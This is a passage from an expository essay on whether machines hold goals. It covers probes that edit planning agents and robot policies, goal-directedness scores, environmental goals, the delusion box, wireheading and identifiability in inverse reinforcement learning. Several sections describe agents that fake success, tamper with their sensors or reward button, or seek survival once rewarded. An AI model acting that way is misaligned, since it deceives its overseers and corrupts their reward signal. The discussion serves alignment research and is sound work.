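The cheese is visible in the picture, so it isn't surprising that the network keeps track of it, but a route that an agent hasn't yet taken is not in any picture. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for representations of such routes in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A box in the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It does three rounds of internal computation before each move, and each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square.

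From those numbers, the researchers tried to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both have five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The probe gives each answer *k* a score,

score of k = wₖ · g,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers, wₖ is a list of 32 weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. With only 160 weights for the five answers, such a probe can't work out a route by itself. It still did far better than probes that saw the board instead of the agent's activations.

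The highest-scoring answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start, the routes became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

To find out whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route:

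new g = g + wₖ.

An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent itself in some levels and for a box in others.

| Layer edited | Agent's walk | Agent's walk, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

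Random edits succeeded up to a third of the time, so a few successful examples would have proved little without a control. The test levels were also less varied than their number suggests, since the 200 levels of each kind are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, this is good evidence that a network can learn to store what it will bring about, because the same weights used to read the route can also be used to change it. Alexander's blue-minimizing robot has no such prediction to edit. However, the edits changed the route but not the purpose, since the boxes still ended up on targets.

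### Targets inside robot policies

Researchers have since tried similar methods on vision-language-action models. These models take commands in words, but the question is still whether the network represents the chosen object in a form that steers the arm. In an early attempt, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) changed how an arm moved but not where it was going. They raised the activity of units associated with words such as "fast" or "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" units produced movements about 28% larger than activating the "slow" ones.

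Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, came closer to editing a target. They fitted a linear probe to predict what a robot running π0.5 would do, then made the smallest change to the activations that would give the probe a desired reading:

change = (desired reading − current reading) × w / ‖w‖².

Here *w* is the probe's list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the reading has to rise by 5, the two activations change by 5 × 3/25 = 0.6 and 5 × 4/25 = 0.8. The reading then rises by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. They tested separately whether the robot's behaviour follows the reading, using a real arm and 50 trials per method.

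| Desired behaviour | No edit | Asking in words | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |
| Pick up a full mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |

The edits worked much better than words, so the network apparently contains a choice of object that instructions don't reliably control. But without an edit, the policy already picked each object about half the time, and the researchers fitted the probe to those same runs. So an edit could settle a choice between two things the robot already did, but it may not be able to send the arm to an arbitrary object in view.

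An object's position can be easy to read from a controller's activations but hard to use for steering the robot. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot told to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. Simple probes recovered the positions of both mugs fairly well. But when the researchers edited the activations along the direction that reads the white mug's height, the mug moved about 2 mm the wrong way. Editing along a direction that accounted for how the model turns activations into actions moved it about 13 mm the right way. Even with this method, steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper only about 3 cm closer to it after 2.4 seconds, and the arm still went for the white mug first.

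In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them wholesale into the same policy while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if it closed its gripper on empty air.

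Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, but the experiment doesn't fully support that. They overwrote the last two of 18 layers in the part of the network that generates actions, where the activations are probably close to a finished movement command. Replaying copied activations there would send the arm to the old position even if earlier layers had tracked the object. Without the copied activations, the arm did go to the object's new position.

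Another of their experiments is better evidence of a stored goal. They gave the models no instruction and edited the image-and-text part of the network at the positions that normally hold an instruction. This restored the choice of task in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

They also found that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. This matches what Jiang and colleagues found when they changed the object's name in the instruction.

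The size of a change in a network's activations is also a poor guide to its effect on the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions and used activation patching, which copies activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one. If the action moves back towards the original, the copied activations influence it. In GR00T N1.7, reversing words such as "left" had some of the largest effects on the action but barely changed the overall pattern of activations.

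### Scoring behaviour without looking inside

A measure based on behaviour alone would avoid these difficulties and could apply to any machine. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to something if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions. One assumes that the machine picks among its *n* actions at random. The other assumes that it pursues the goal as a noisily rational teacher would, with β at whatever value fits best:

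score = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)].

In their example, a mouse can step left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = 0.69, which makes the probability of stepping towards the cheese e^0.69 / (e^0.69 + e^−0.69) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

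| What the mouse does | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
| --- | --- |
| Steps towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always steps towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always steps away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always steps left | 0 |
| Steps at random | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because the cheese's position predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random results a negative score would distinguish the two. The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers, which is a harder problem. The mouse that always steps left scores zero for the goal of taking the cheese, but it would get the maximum for the goal of stepping left. Any machine with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the goal of producing those responses. A machine may also score low because nobody considered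 its real target.

The score also depends on where the researcher tests the machine. In the maze network's training mazes, a policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner would behave almost identically and get similar scores. The researcher could tell them apart only by testing in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

The score also cannot show whether a machine stores its target. A Braitenberg vehicle wired to turn towards a lamp would score the same as a planner that keeps the lamp's position in memory, as long as both made the same moves. A separate test, such as switching off the lamp halfway, would probably reveal the difference.

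### What inspection can settle

Some researchers doubt that any test can settle whether a machine has a goal. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues this from physics. Goal-directed behaviour takes many starting states to one final state, as when a football from anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. This lowers the system's entropy, roughly the number of states it could be in. But the laws of physics are reversible, so whether entropy falls depends on how the observer describes the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar doubt about tests of a network's internals, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

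The experiments only partly resolve this doubt. Nothing in the maze network establishes that its 11 channels represent a goal rather than just record where the cheese is, so two researchers could describe the channels differently and agree about every result. But their descriptions don't affect where the network goes after someone edits a channel. The Sokoban agent's routes are more than a convenient description, because changing them changes the agent's behavior in ways predictable from their content. The view that goals exist only in the description is easier to defend for Braitenberg's vehicles and Brooks's early robots, which have nothing comparable to edit.

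The results are less encouraging for checking a robot's goal before using it. In all these studies, the researchers knew what to look for, whether cheese, boxes or a banana, and most needed many labelled runs to find it. A probe for the mug's position doesn't show whether the network also steers by something else, as the maze network did with the corner. A correct reading can also falsely reassure, since π0.5 encodes instructions that it doesn't follow. A failed probe doesn't prove that the network has no representation of its target, because the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

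Inspection is more useful to an engineer who already suspects a particular wrong target. Suppose the engineer suspects that a mug-pushing arm has learned to aim for a dark patch on the table where the coaster usually lies. The engineer can look for activations that track the patch, edit them, and see whether the arm changes its aim to match. If it does, the suspicion was right. If it doesn't, the network may still track the patch somewhere else, as the maze network apparently did with the cheese.

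## Whether the machine pursues the object or only its appearance

In September 1943, German submarines in the Atlantic began firing torpedoes that steered towards the noise of ships' propellers. According to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*, two convoys lost six merchant ships and three escorts in five days of attacks. The Canadian navy started work on a decoy on the third day, tested it at sea the next day, and soon had 400 sets. The decoy was a set of metal bars that clashed loudly as a ship towed them. A later version trailed about 180 metres behind the ship. In April 1944, a telegraphist watched a torpedo strike the decoy behind the frigate *Waskesiu* and explode without damaging the ship.

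The torpedo steered only by sound, and the decoy made the kind of sound it followed. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that the goal of such a torpedo is the source of the sound. By that standard, a torpedo that hit the decoy reached its goal, although its builders wanted it to hit ships.

Training can produce a similar error without an enemy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the robot hand mentioned earlier, which moved between the camera and an object so that human judges thought it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

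The method behind this experiment, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random. It also collects new comparisons throughout training, so that people can correct a reward function that scores strange behaviour too highly. Neither measure helps much with the false grasp, because people made a consistent mistake and the reward function learned it accurately.

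An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world rather than the machine's observations. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a button when they see the apricot, which gives the machine a reward. This works as long as the machine can get the reward only by providing a real apricot. It can fail if the machine can make a convincing fake, press the button itself, change the signal the button sends, or take over the reward signal directly.

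### Pointing at a strawberry

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* argues that a capable learner may acquire the wrong goal even if people label its examples honestly. In this example, the machine should get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another watches and presses a button to label each strawberry. Each press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

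strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → watcher sees it → watcher judges it to be a strawberry → watcher presses the button.

The people mean to point at the strawberry, but the labels record only button presses. A concept near the end of the chain can predict the labels better than one near the start, because everything that affects a label has to act through the last link. If the watcher slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the concept "strawberry" can't explain the label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" covers both the scarf and the strawberries.

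Suppose the watcher labels 1,000 objects. Ten are plastic strawberries that fool the watcher, who labels them "yes", and the other 990 labels are correct. A learner compares two hypotheses about what "yes" means. The first, "it is a real strawberry", can explain the ten mistakes only if the labels are noisy, and a noise rate of 1% fits best. Under this hypothesis, each correct label has a probability of 0.99 and each mistaken one has a probability of 0.01. Under the second, "it looks like a strawberry to the watcher", every label has a probability of 1.

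| Hypothesis | Log probability of 990 correct labels | Log probability of 10 labels on fakes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real strawberry, with 1% noise | 990 × log 0.99 = −9.9 | 10 × log 0.01 = −46.1 | −56.0 |
| Looks like one to the watcher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is 56 nats (natural-log units), so the labels are about 2 × 10²⁴ times as probable if "yes" means that the object looks like a strawberry.

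A learner may also favour simpler hypotheses. In one common scheme, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability. Since 56 nats is about 81 bits, the learner prefers "real strawberry" only if its description is more than 81 bits shorter, which is roughly ten typed characters. Describing how people recognise fruit from scratch would take far more than that, but a learner that already has a model of people only needs to add a reference to it. The evidence also grows with the data, while the penalty for a longer description stays fixed. With 10,000 labels and the same share of fakes, the evidence against "real strawberry" is about 808 bits.

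The machine's own experiments can make the problem worse. To test whether labels follow appearances, the machine might put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, and the watcher would press the button for "yes". The machine would also get a "yes" if it pressed the button itself while the pedestal was empty. Arbital points out that such experiments interfere with the channel people meant to use to tell the machine what they wanted.

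### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on the ten fakes. If the watcher makes no mistakes, both hypotheses fit perfectly and the simpler one wins. An engineer can do better by including fakes on purpose, cutting every object open, and labelling the fakes "no". With ten such fakes among 1,000 objects, "looks like a strawberry" fits only with the 1% noise rate, so it loses by 56 nats. However, "what the watcher accepts after cutting it open" still fits as well as "real strawberry". Careful labelling can rule out a particular false appearance, but not a hypothesis about the people who gave the labels.

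Random mistakes count against both hypotheses equally, unless the learner can predict them from something like the banana peel. The argument therefore works only if the mistakes have a pattern and the learner can find it.

Many current systems can't represent the person watching them. The classifier in the mug experiment received only a small camera image, so it had no way to learn about buttons or the psychology of the person labelling its pictures. But it had to give the same score to any two scenes that produced the same image, including a real mug and a good enough photograph of one. A simple learner can therefore mistake an appearance for an object without any concept of a labeller. The greater concern on Arbital is a machine that learns about strawberries early and comes to understand people later, when it is already capable enough to exploit the difference.

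Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would switch goals. Some argue that the order of learning matters. A network that already earns high rewards by finding strawberries gets few corrections, so by the time it understands the watcher, training has little effect on its goal. Others reply that the remaining errors still favour the concept that predicts the labels more accurately, and that the labels never favour the strawberry over an accurate model of the labelling process. The calculation with 1,000 labels can't settle this, because training a network doesn't involve listing every hypothesis and choosing the best. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs probably starts with useful features for fruit and none for this watcher's mistakes, which biases it towards the intended concept. The size of that bias in bits is hard to estimate.

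Arbital also considers some remedies. A conservative machine would stay close to the labelled examples, even getting the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket. Another machine might describe the competing concepts to people and ask which they meant, without testing them on real objects. Designers could also forbid the strawberry concept to depend on the machine's model of the watcher, but the forbidden concept might come back as a very complicated property of the object that matches whatever would fool the watcher.

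### The delusion box

Making a plastic strawberry takes work, and a machine that can alter its own sensors may have an easier option. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and an agent's sensors. If the world would deliver the observation oₑ, the agent instead receives

o = d(oₑ),

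where *d* is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first *d* leaves everything unchanged. The agents in the study are idealised learners with no limit on their computing power.

A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r̄* the average reward the agent would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step on average. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward in a world with no box can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box if

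P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.8 per step, the threshold is about 83%, and the agent can become that confident by exploring.

Another of the agents resembles a robot with a goal image. Its goal is to make its observations pass a test, and each step of delay halves the value of passing. If the real job takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in two, the job is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the box *P* × 2⁻², so the agent prefers the box once *P* exceeds 1/256.

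Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that tries to predict its observations, and it uses the box to make them predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which doesn't use the box consistently because it learns nothing new about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself. This doesn't help a designer much if the goal is to put a mug on a coaster, because an agent can seek knowledge without doing that.

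They then let the environment alter the agent's code. Once the box supplies full reward, the reward-maximising agent has nothing more to gain, but it would lose its reward if something changed its code. In the special case they analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

Current robot arms have no delusion box, but a photograph can serve as a crude one. A planner that compares camera features with those of a goal image would give the highest score to a photograph of the finished job held in front of the lens. The arms in the *V-JEPA 2* and *RoboJEPA* tests had no such photograph to pick up, so moving the real object was the practical way to match the goal.

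### Scoring the predicted world

A common proposal is to build the scoring into the planner. An ordinary reward-maximising planner predicts what number its reward device will output, so it scores well by rewiring the device to output 1. An observation-utility agent instead scores each predicted future with its current utility function. If it considers rewiring that function and leaving the plate empty, it scores that future as the current function scores an empty plate.

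The idea comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Its agents can also be uncertain about which utility function is right, and learn about it from whatever their designers define as evidence. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the related conclusion that an agent's changes to its own code are harmless only if the agent foresees their effects and judges the future with its current utility function.

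This protects the scoring function but not the sensors. If the function takes camera images as input, a future with a photograph over the lens still scores well. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski describes a system that has learned to recognise bridge-building from observations and could succeed by showing its own camera a video of a bridge being built. Designers could add such videos to the training examples and label them "no", but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

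In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes calculating utility from the states of a learned world model. In one example, the world has three on-off variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent observes two of them and earns utility by matching its action to the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite its observations, which amounts to a delusion box.

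Overwriting its sensors wouldn't make the agent's action match the hidden variable, but it would stop the agent from noticing disturbances. After 70 steps without looking, the chance that no disturbance has happened is 0.99⁷⁰, or about a half. The agent predicts that its guesses would get worse, so it leaves its sensors alone. Hibbard notes that this reason to keep looking disappears in a perfectly predictable world, once the agent has an accurate model.

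| What the planner scores | Can it gain by rewiring the scorer? | Can it gain by covering the lens with a photograph? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted output of a reward device | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted camera images, using the present function | No | Yes |
| Predicted presence of the object, using the present function | No | No, if the model is accurate |

The last row depends on both the model and the choice of function. Wei Dai's imaginary planning robot, described earlier, fires at holograms because its model wrongly predicts that the shots will remove them. Hibbard later conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model become errors in the utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some functions of the world's state directly favour self-delusion. The camera is also part of the world, so "the camera is showing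 a strawberry" is as much a fact about the world as "there is a strawberry on the pedestal". A world model makes an environmental goal possible, but someone still has to connect the goal to the right part of the model.

### Finding the strawberry in the machine's model

If engineers wrote the world model by hand, they would know which variable stood for the strawberry, but a learned model may contain millions of unlabeled numbers. Hibbard suggested that designers describe what they care about with text, pictures or sounds, and that software match the description to a structure in the model. He assumed this software would exist and didn't explain how to build it.

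Demski considers training a classifier on the model's states, using examples of bridges that people have labelled. If the machine then found a new trick with a video screen, the classifier could reject it because the predicted state contained no bridge. But the pointing argument applies here too. The classifier could instead learn "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building when training this system", which is also a fact about the world and fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples can't rule this out, since it agrees with whatever label people give a new example.

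Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels bridges. Their answers would help distinguish the intended concept, which includes that bridge, from a concept of whatever gets labelled a bridge, which doesn't. To ask such questions, the machine would have to turn states of its own model into descriptions people could understand, which is itself a hard problem.

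In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people care about depends mostly on latent variables, which they infer but don't observe directly. For example, someone may want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even though they will never find out whether that person is. A false report wouldn't satisfy that wish. To serve such a goal, a machine needs to identify what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the variables in the human's model.

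Sometimes nothing in the machine's model of the world corresponds to what a person wants. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If the machine adopted that person's model, it would make bad predictions, but a better model would contain no ghosts to make happy. Watching how the person behaves doesn't solve this, because people act on their estimates of the world, including mistaken ones.

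Ordinary objects should be easier. As Wentworth points out, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. The pattern could therefore be useful even to a machine with a very different model of the world. The same is probably true of strawberries and mugs, which is some reason to expect a good world model to contain something close to these concepts. But a training method could still attach the goal to the camera's picture of the object instead of to that part of the model.

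A correct connection can also break when the machine improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose designers define a target temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, and the machine later adopts a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms as separate objects. The old definition then gives no score to any state in the new model.

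In a smaller example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. de Blanc's method searches for a translation from the new positions to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction. It can then predict a move in the new model by translating the agent's position into the old model, predicting the move there, and translating the result back. The software adjusts both translations until such indirect predictions, and the predicted sensor readings, are as close as possible to the direct ones. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

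| Position in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching position in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The goal moves from position 4 in the old model to position 5 in the new one, which is still the right-hand end. If the old goal had been position 3, the translation would give new position 4 a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to position 4. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. With Demski's classifier, the machine can instead handle the change by keeping the original labelled examples and retraining the classifier on its new model.

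Goals about sensor readings still apply when a machine's model of the world changes, because the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc recognises this advantage but rejects such goals, since designers care about what happens in the world and a machine might manipulate the readings. For example, a thermostat's setting would still apply under a new theory of physics, but a lamp placed under the sensor would still distort its reading of the room's temperature.

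### Attempts to learn environmental goals

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes what a convincing demonstration would require. The system would need a causal model of its surroundings and the ability to learn goals about either its sense data or their causes. It would pass if it pursued the real object even when it had an opportunity to fake its observations. Success in an ordinary robot test is weak evidence of an environmental goal, because the robot usually has no easier way to produce the right appearance.

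Arbital proposes a toy version that nobody had tested when the article was written. Early in training, the agent's actions are so limited that it can earn a reward only by producing an apricot. The range of actions then widens to include easier ways to get the same reward, and an agent trained by ordinary methods would probably switch to them. To prevent this, the designers could widen the range several times while an extra signal marks the fake successes, then turn off the extra signal and widen the range again. The agent would pass if it used its new abilities to produce apricots more effectively and left the reward signal alone.

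Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, comments in the article that such an agent might learn only to avoid tampering with its own reward. If someone else tampered with the reward button, an agent with a goal about apricots would be more likely to keep producing apricots. This suggests a useful extra test, breaking the link between reward and apricots after training.

*Half-baked idea*, an informal forum post, makes a more direct proposal. Suppose a machine watches a room full of animals through a camera. Software first describes how the shapes in the video behave, including their speeds and continuous movements. It then looks for the model of the world that contains the most objects behaving this way. A model of the camera's screen contains only the shapes in view, but a model of the world also contains animals elsewhere, so the software should choose the latter. The goal would then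 refer to the animals in that model.

The proposal is incomplete, as its title states. Without a limit on complexity, the software could invent any number of animal-like objects to improve its score. One commenter also objected that the search might settle on atoms or individual cells instead of whole animals. The post reports no experiment, and its example is an imaginary video game in which everything is made of small balls.

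### Cameras, touch and inspection

Robot builders can reduce the problem without solving it by making a false appearance harder to produce than the real result. The white lines did this by helping human judges see that the grasp was false. A camera at the side would also have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

*OHP-RL* (2026) describes a robot arm with force and torque sensors and three cameras, one on its wrist, one in front and one at the side. The researchers included these sensors for manipulation in general, not to guard against deception, but a similar arrangement could catch many false successes.

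More cameras help less during training than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a bad pose has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three cameras. Only about one bad pose in a thousand will fool all three. But an arm that tries 10,000 bad poses will find about ten that do, and if the reward depends on the cameras, training will reinforce those ten. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a realistic plastic strawberry would fool every camera.

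Touch provides a different kind of evidence. A 300-gram mug pulls down on a gripper with a force of about 3 newtons, while an empty gripper in front of the mug carries no such load. A gripper pushing up against the underside of a shelf could produce the same reading, so software should also move the gripper through open space and check that the load moves with it. This is a more thorough test than a single reading, although a weighted fake mug would still pass.

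An outcome check that the robot can't influence is stronger. After the arm has stopped, a person could move it out of the way, lift the mug and inspect the coaster. The person shouldn't use the results as rewards, because training would then favour anything that passed the inspection. In the strawberry example, the inspection would become one more link between the object and the label.

Even a check that engineers use only to choose between finished policies becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a faulty policy has a 5% chance of passing, and the engineers keep retraining until one passes. If the first 20 policies are all faulty, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the engineers reserve a second, independent check with the same error rate for the policy they choose, the chance that a faulty policy passes both falls to about 3%.

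## What examples leave undecided about the goal

Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to tidy a table by putting a red mug on the left-hand shelf in each of three demonstrations. The mug is always the only mug on the table, the only red object and the object nearest the robot. "Red things go left", "mugs go left" and "the nearest object goes left" therefore fit the demonstrations equally well.

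Each rule gives the three demonstrations a probability of 1, so by Bayes's theorem they don't change the odds between the rules. A robot that starts by giving the rules probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% will keep those probabilities after three demonstrations, or after three hundred of the same kind. This teacher makes no mistakes, unlike the watcher whose occasional mistakes in labeling strawberries misled the learner.

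A fourth demonstration helps only if the rules disagree about it.

| Objects on the table, nearest first | Red things go left | Mugs go left | The nearest object goes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red mug, green box | Red mug | Red mug | Red mug |
| Blue mug, red bowl | Red bowl | Blue mug | Blue mug |
| Green box, blue mug, red bowl | Red bowl | Blue mug | Green box |

With the green box in front, the blue mug behind it and the red bowl at the back, each object the person could move fits only one rule on the list. If the person moves none of them, every rule on the list is wrong, and the robot should consider a narrower one, such as "red mugs go left".

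A neural network has no such list of rules, so its design and training determine which pattern it learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in simulated mazes, then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, following colour instead of shape. A robot trained on the red mug might also sort by colour, though one experiment in simple mazes is weak evidence about a robot arm.

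### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the software chooses among all possible reward functions, so the ambiguity is much greater. If the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses this example to explain the problem that Ng and Russell tackled in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed a teacher who always acts optimally, and proposed choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the teacher's behaviour from the alternatives. This method excludes the zero reward, but it gives no evidence that the teacher has the chosen reward in mind.

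If we assume the teacher is noisily rational, we can also rule out the zero reward. Such a teacher would choose at random if the reward were always zero, so one who walks round the rug on nine trips out of ten must have a preference. But many other reward functions still fit the examples.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which rewards explain the same behavior. Different rewards can do so because a choice reflects both the reward for the action itself and the value of the place it leads to. Suppose a teacher in a hallway takes the left door to the kitchen 73% of the time and the right door to the garage otherwise. If the teacher's choices follow a softmax with β = 1 and there is no discounting, a reward of 1 for using the left door and a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen explain this behavior equally well.

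In general, the rewards that fit a noisy teacher's behaviour all have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, π(a|s) is how often the teacher chooses that action in that state, and λ is 1/β. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The function *v* can assign any number to each state. With ten states and four actions, a reward function has 40 numbers. The teacher's behaviour fixes 30 of them and leaves ten free, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The terms with *v* are, on average, a potential-based bonus like the one in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. Since the bonus doesn't change what the teacher does, no number of demonstrations in the same environment can reveal it.

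### Watching the teacher somewhere else

A second environment can separate the two explanations. If builders swap the kitchen and the garage, a teacher who likes the left door will keep using it, but one who wants to be in the kitchen will switch doors.

| What the teacher values | Uses the left door when it leads to the kitchen | Uses the left door when it leads to the garage |
| --- | --- | --- |
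| Left door, 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Kitchen, 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Left door, 0.5, and kitchen, 0.5 | 73% | 50% |

Cao and colleagues proved that two such environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. Two teachers with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough, because the less patient teacher gives less weight to later rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further conditions for two and three teachers.

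The proof assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, that the teacher's noise level is known, and that there are enough observations to determine every choice probability exactly. Real estimates contain errors, which matter more when the environments are similar. In a second house where each door leads to its usual room 90% of the time and to the other room 10%, the kitchen's contribution to the choice falls only from its full value to 0.8 of it. The software has to calculate the kitchen's value from that 0.2 difference, so an error of 0.1 in the measured preference becomes an error of 0.5 in the calculated value.

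A learner that can choose its environments needs surprisingly few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an algorithm that needs a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling the number of states therefore adds only a fixed number of environments. But the algorithm assumes that the learner can observe the teacher in any environment it chooses, and physical settings such as kitchens can't be rebuilt that freely.

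### When the ambiguity does harm

A robot often doesn't need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the examples lead to the same result when used. If the robot works in the hallway where it watched the teacher, it can adopt either explanation, because both lead it to use the left door.

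Examples that leave the reward function undecided can cause problems when actions have different effects in the robot's workplace than in the teacher's. Suppose pushing a mug on the teacher's table is equally likely to leave it standing or tip it over. If rewards depend on the result, the teacher's choices reveal only the average reward for a push. The three reward functions below all give a push an average reward of 1 on that table. On a table with a rubber mat, a push leaves the mug standing 90% of the time, so the three averages differ.

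| Reward if the mug stands | Reward if it tips over | Average on the original table | Average on the mat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | 1 | −1.4 |

A robot that learned the last reward function would behave correctly on the original table, but on the mat it would avoid pushing mugs, even though pushing works best there. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's effects have changed, a reward function that fits the old data could give that action any average reward. A designer can remove this freedom by requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, but the reward could still include the potential-based bonus.

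Comparisons can contain more information when the person makes mistakes. If someone always prefers clip A to clip B, the software learns only that A is better. If they choose A 73% of the time, it can use an assumed formula for how often people make mistakes to calculate that A is better by 1 point. This works only if the person's mistakes follow that formula exactly and they make the same comparison many times, so an engineer shouldn't rely on it.

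### A teacher who may be irrational

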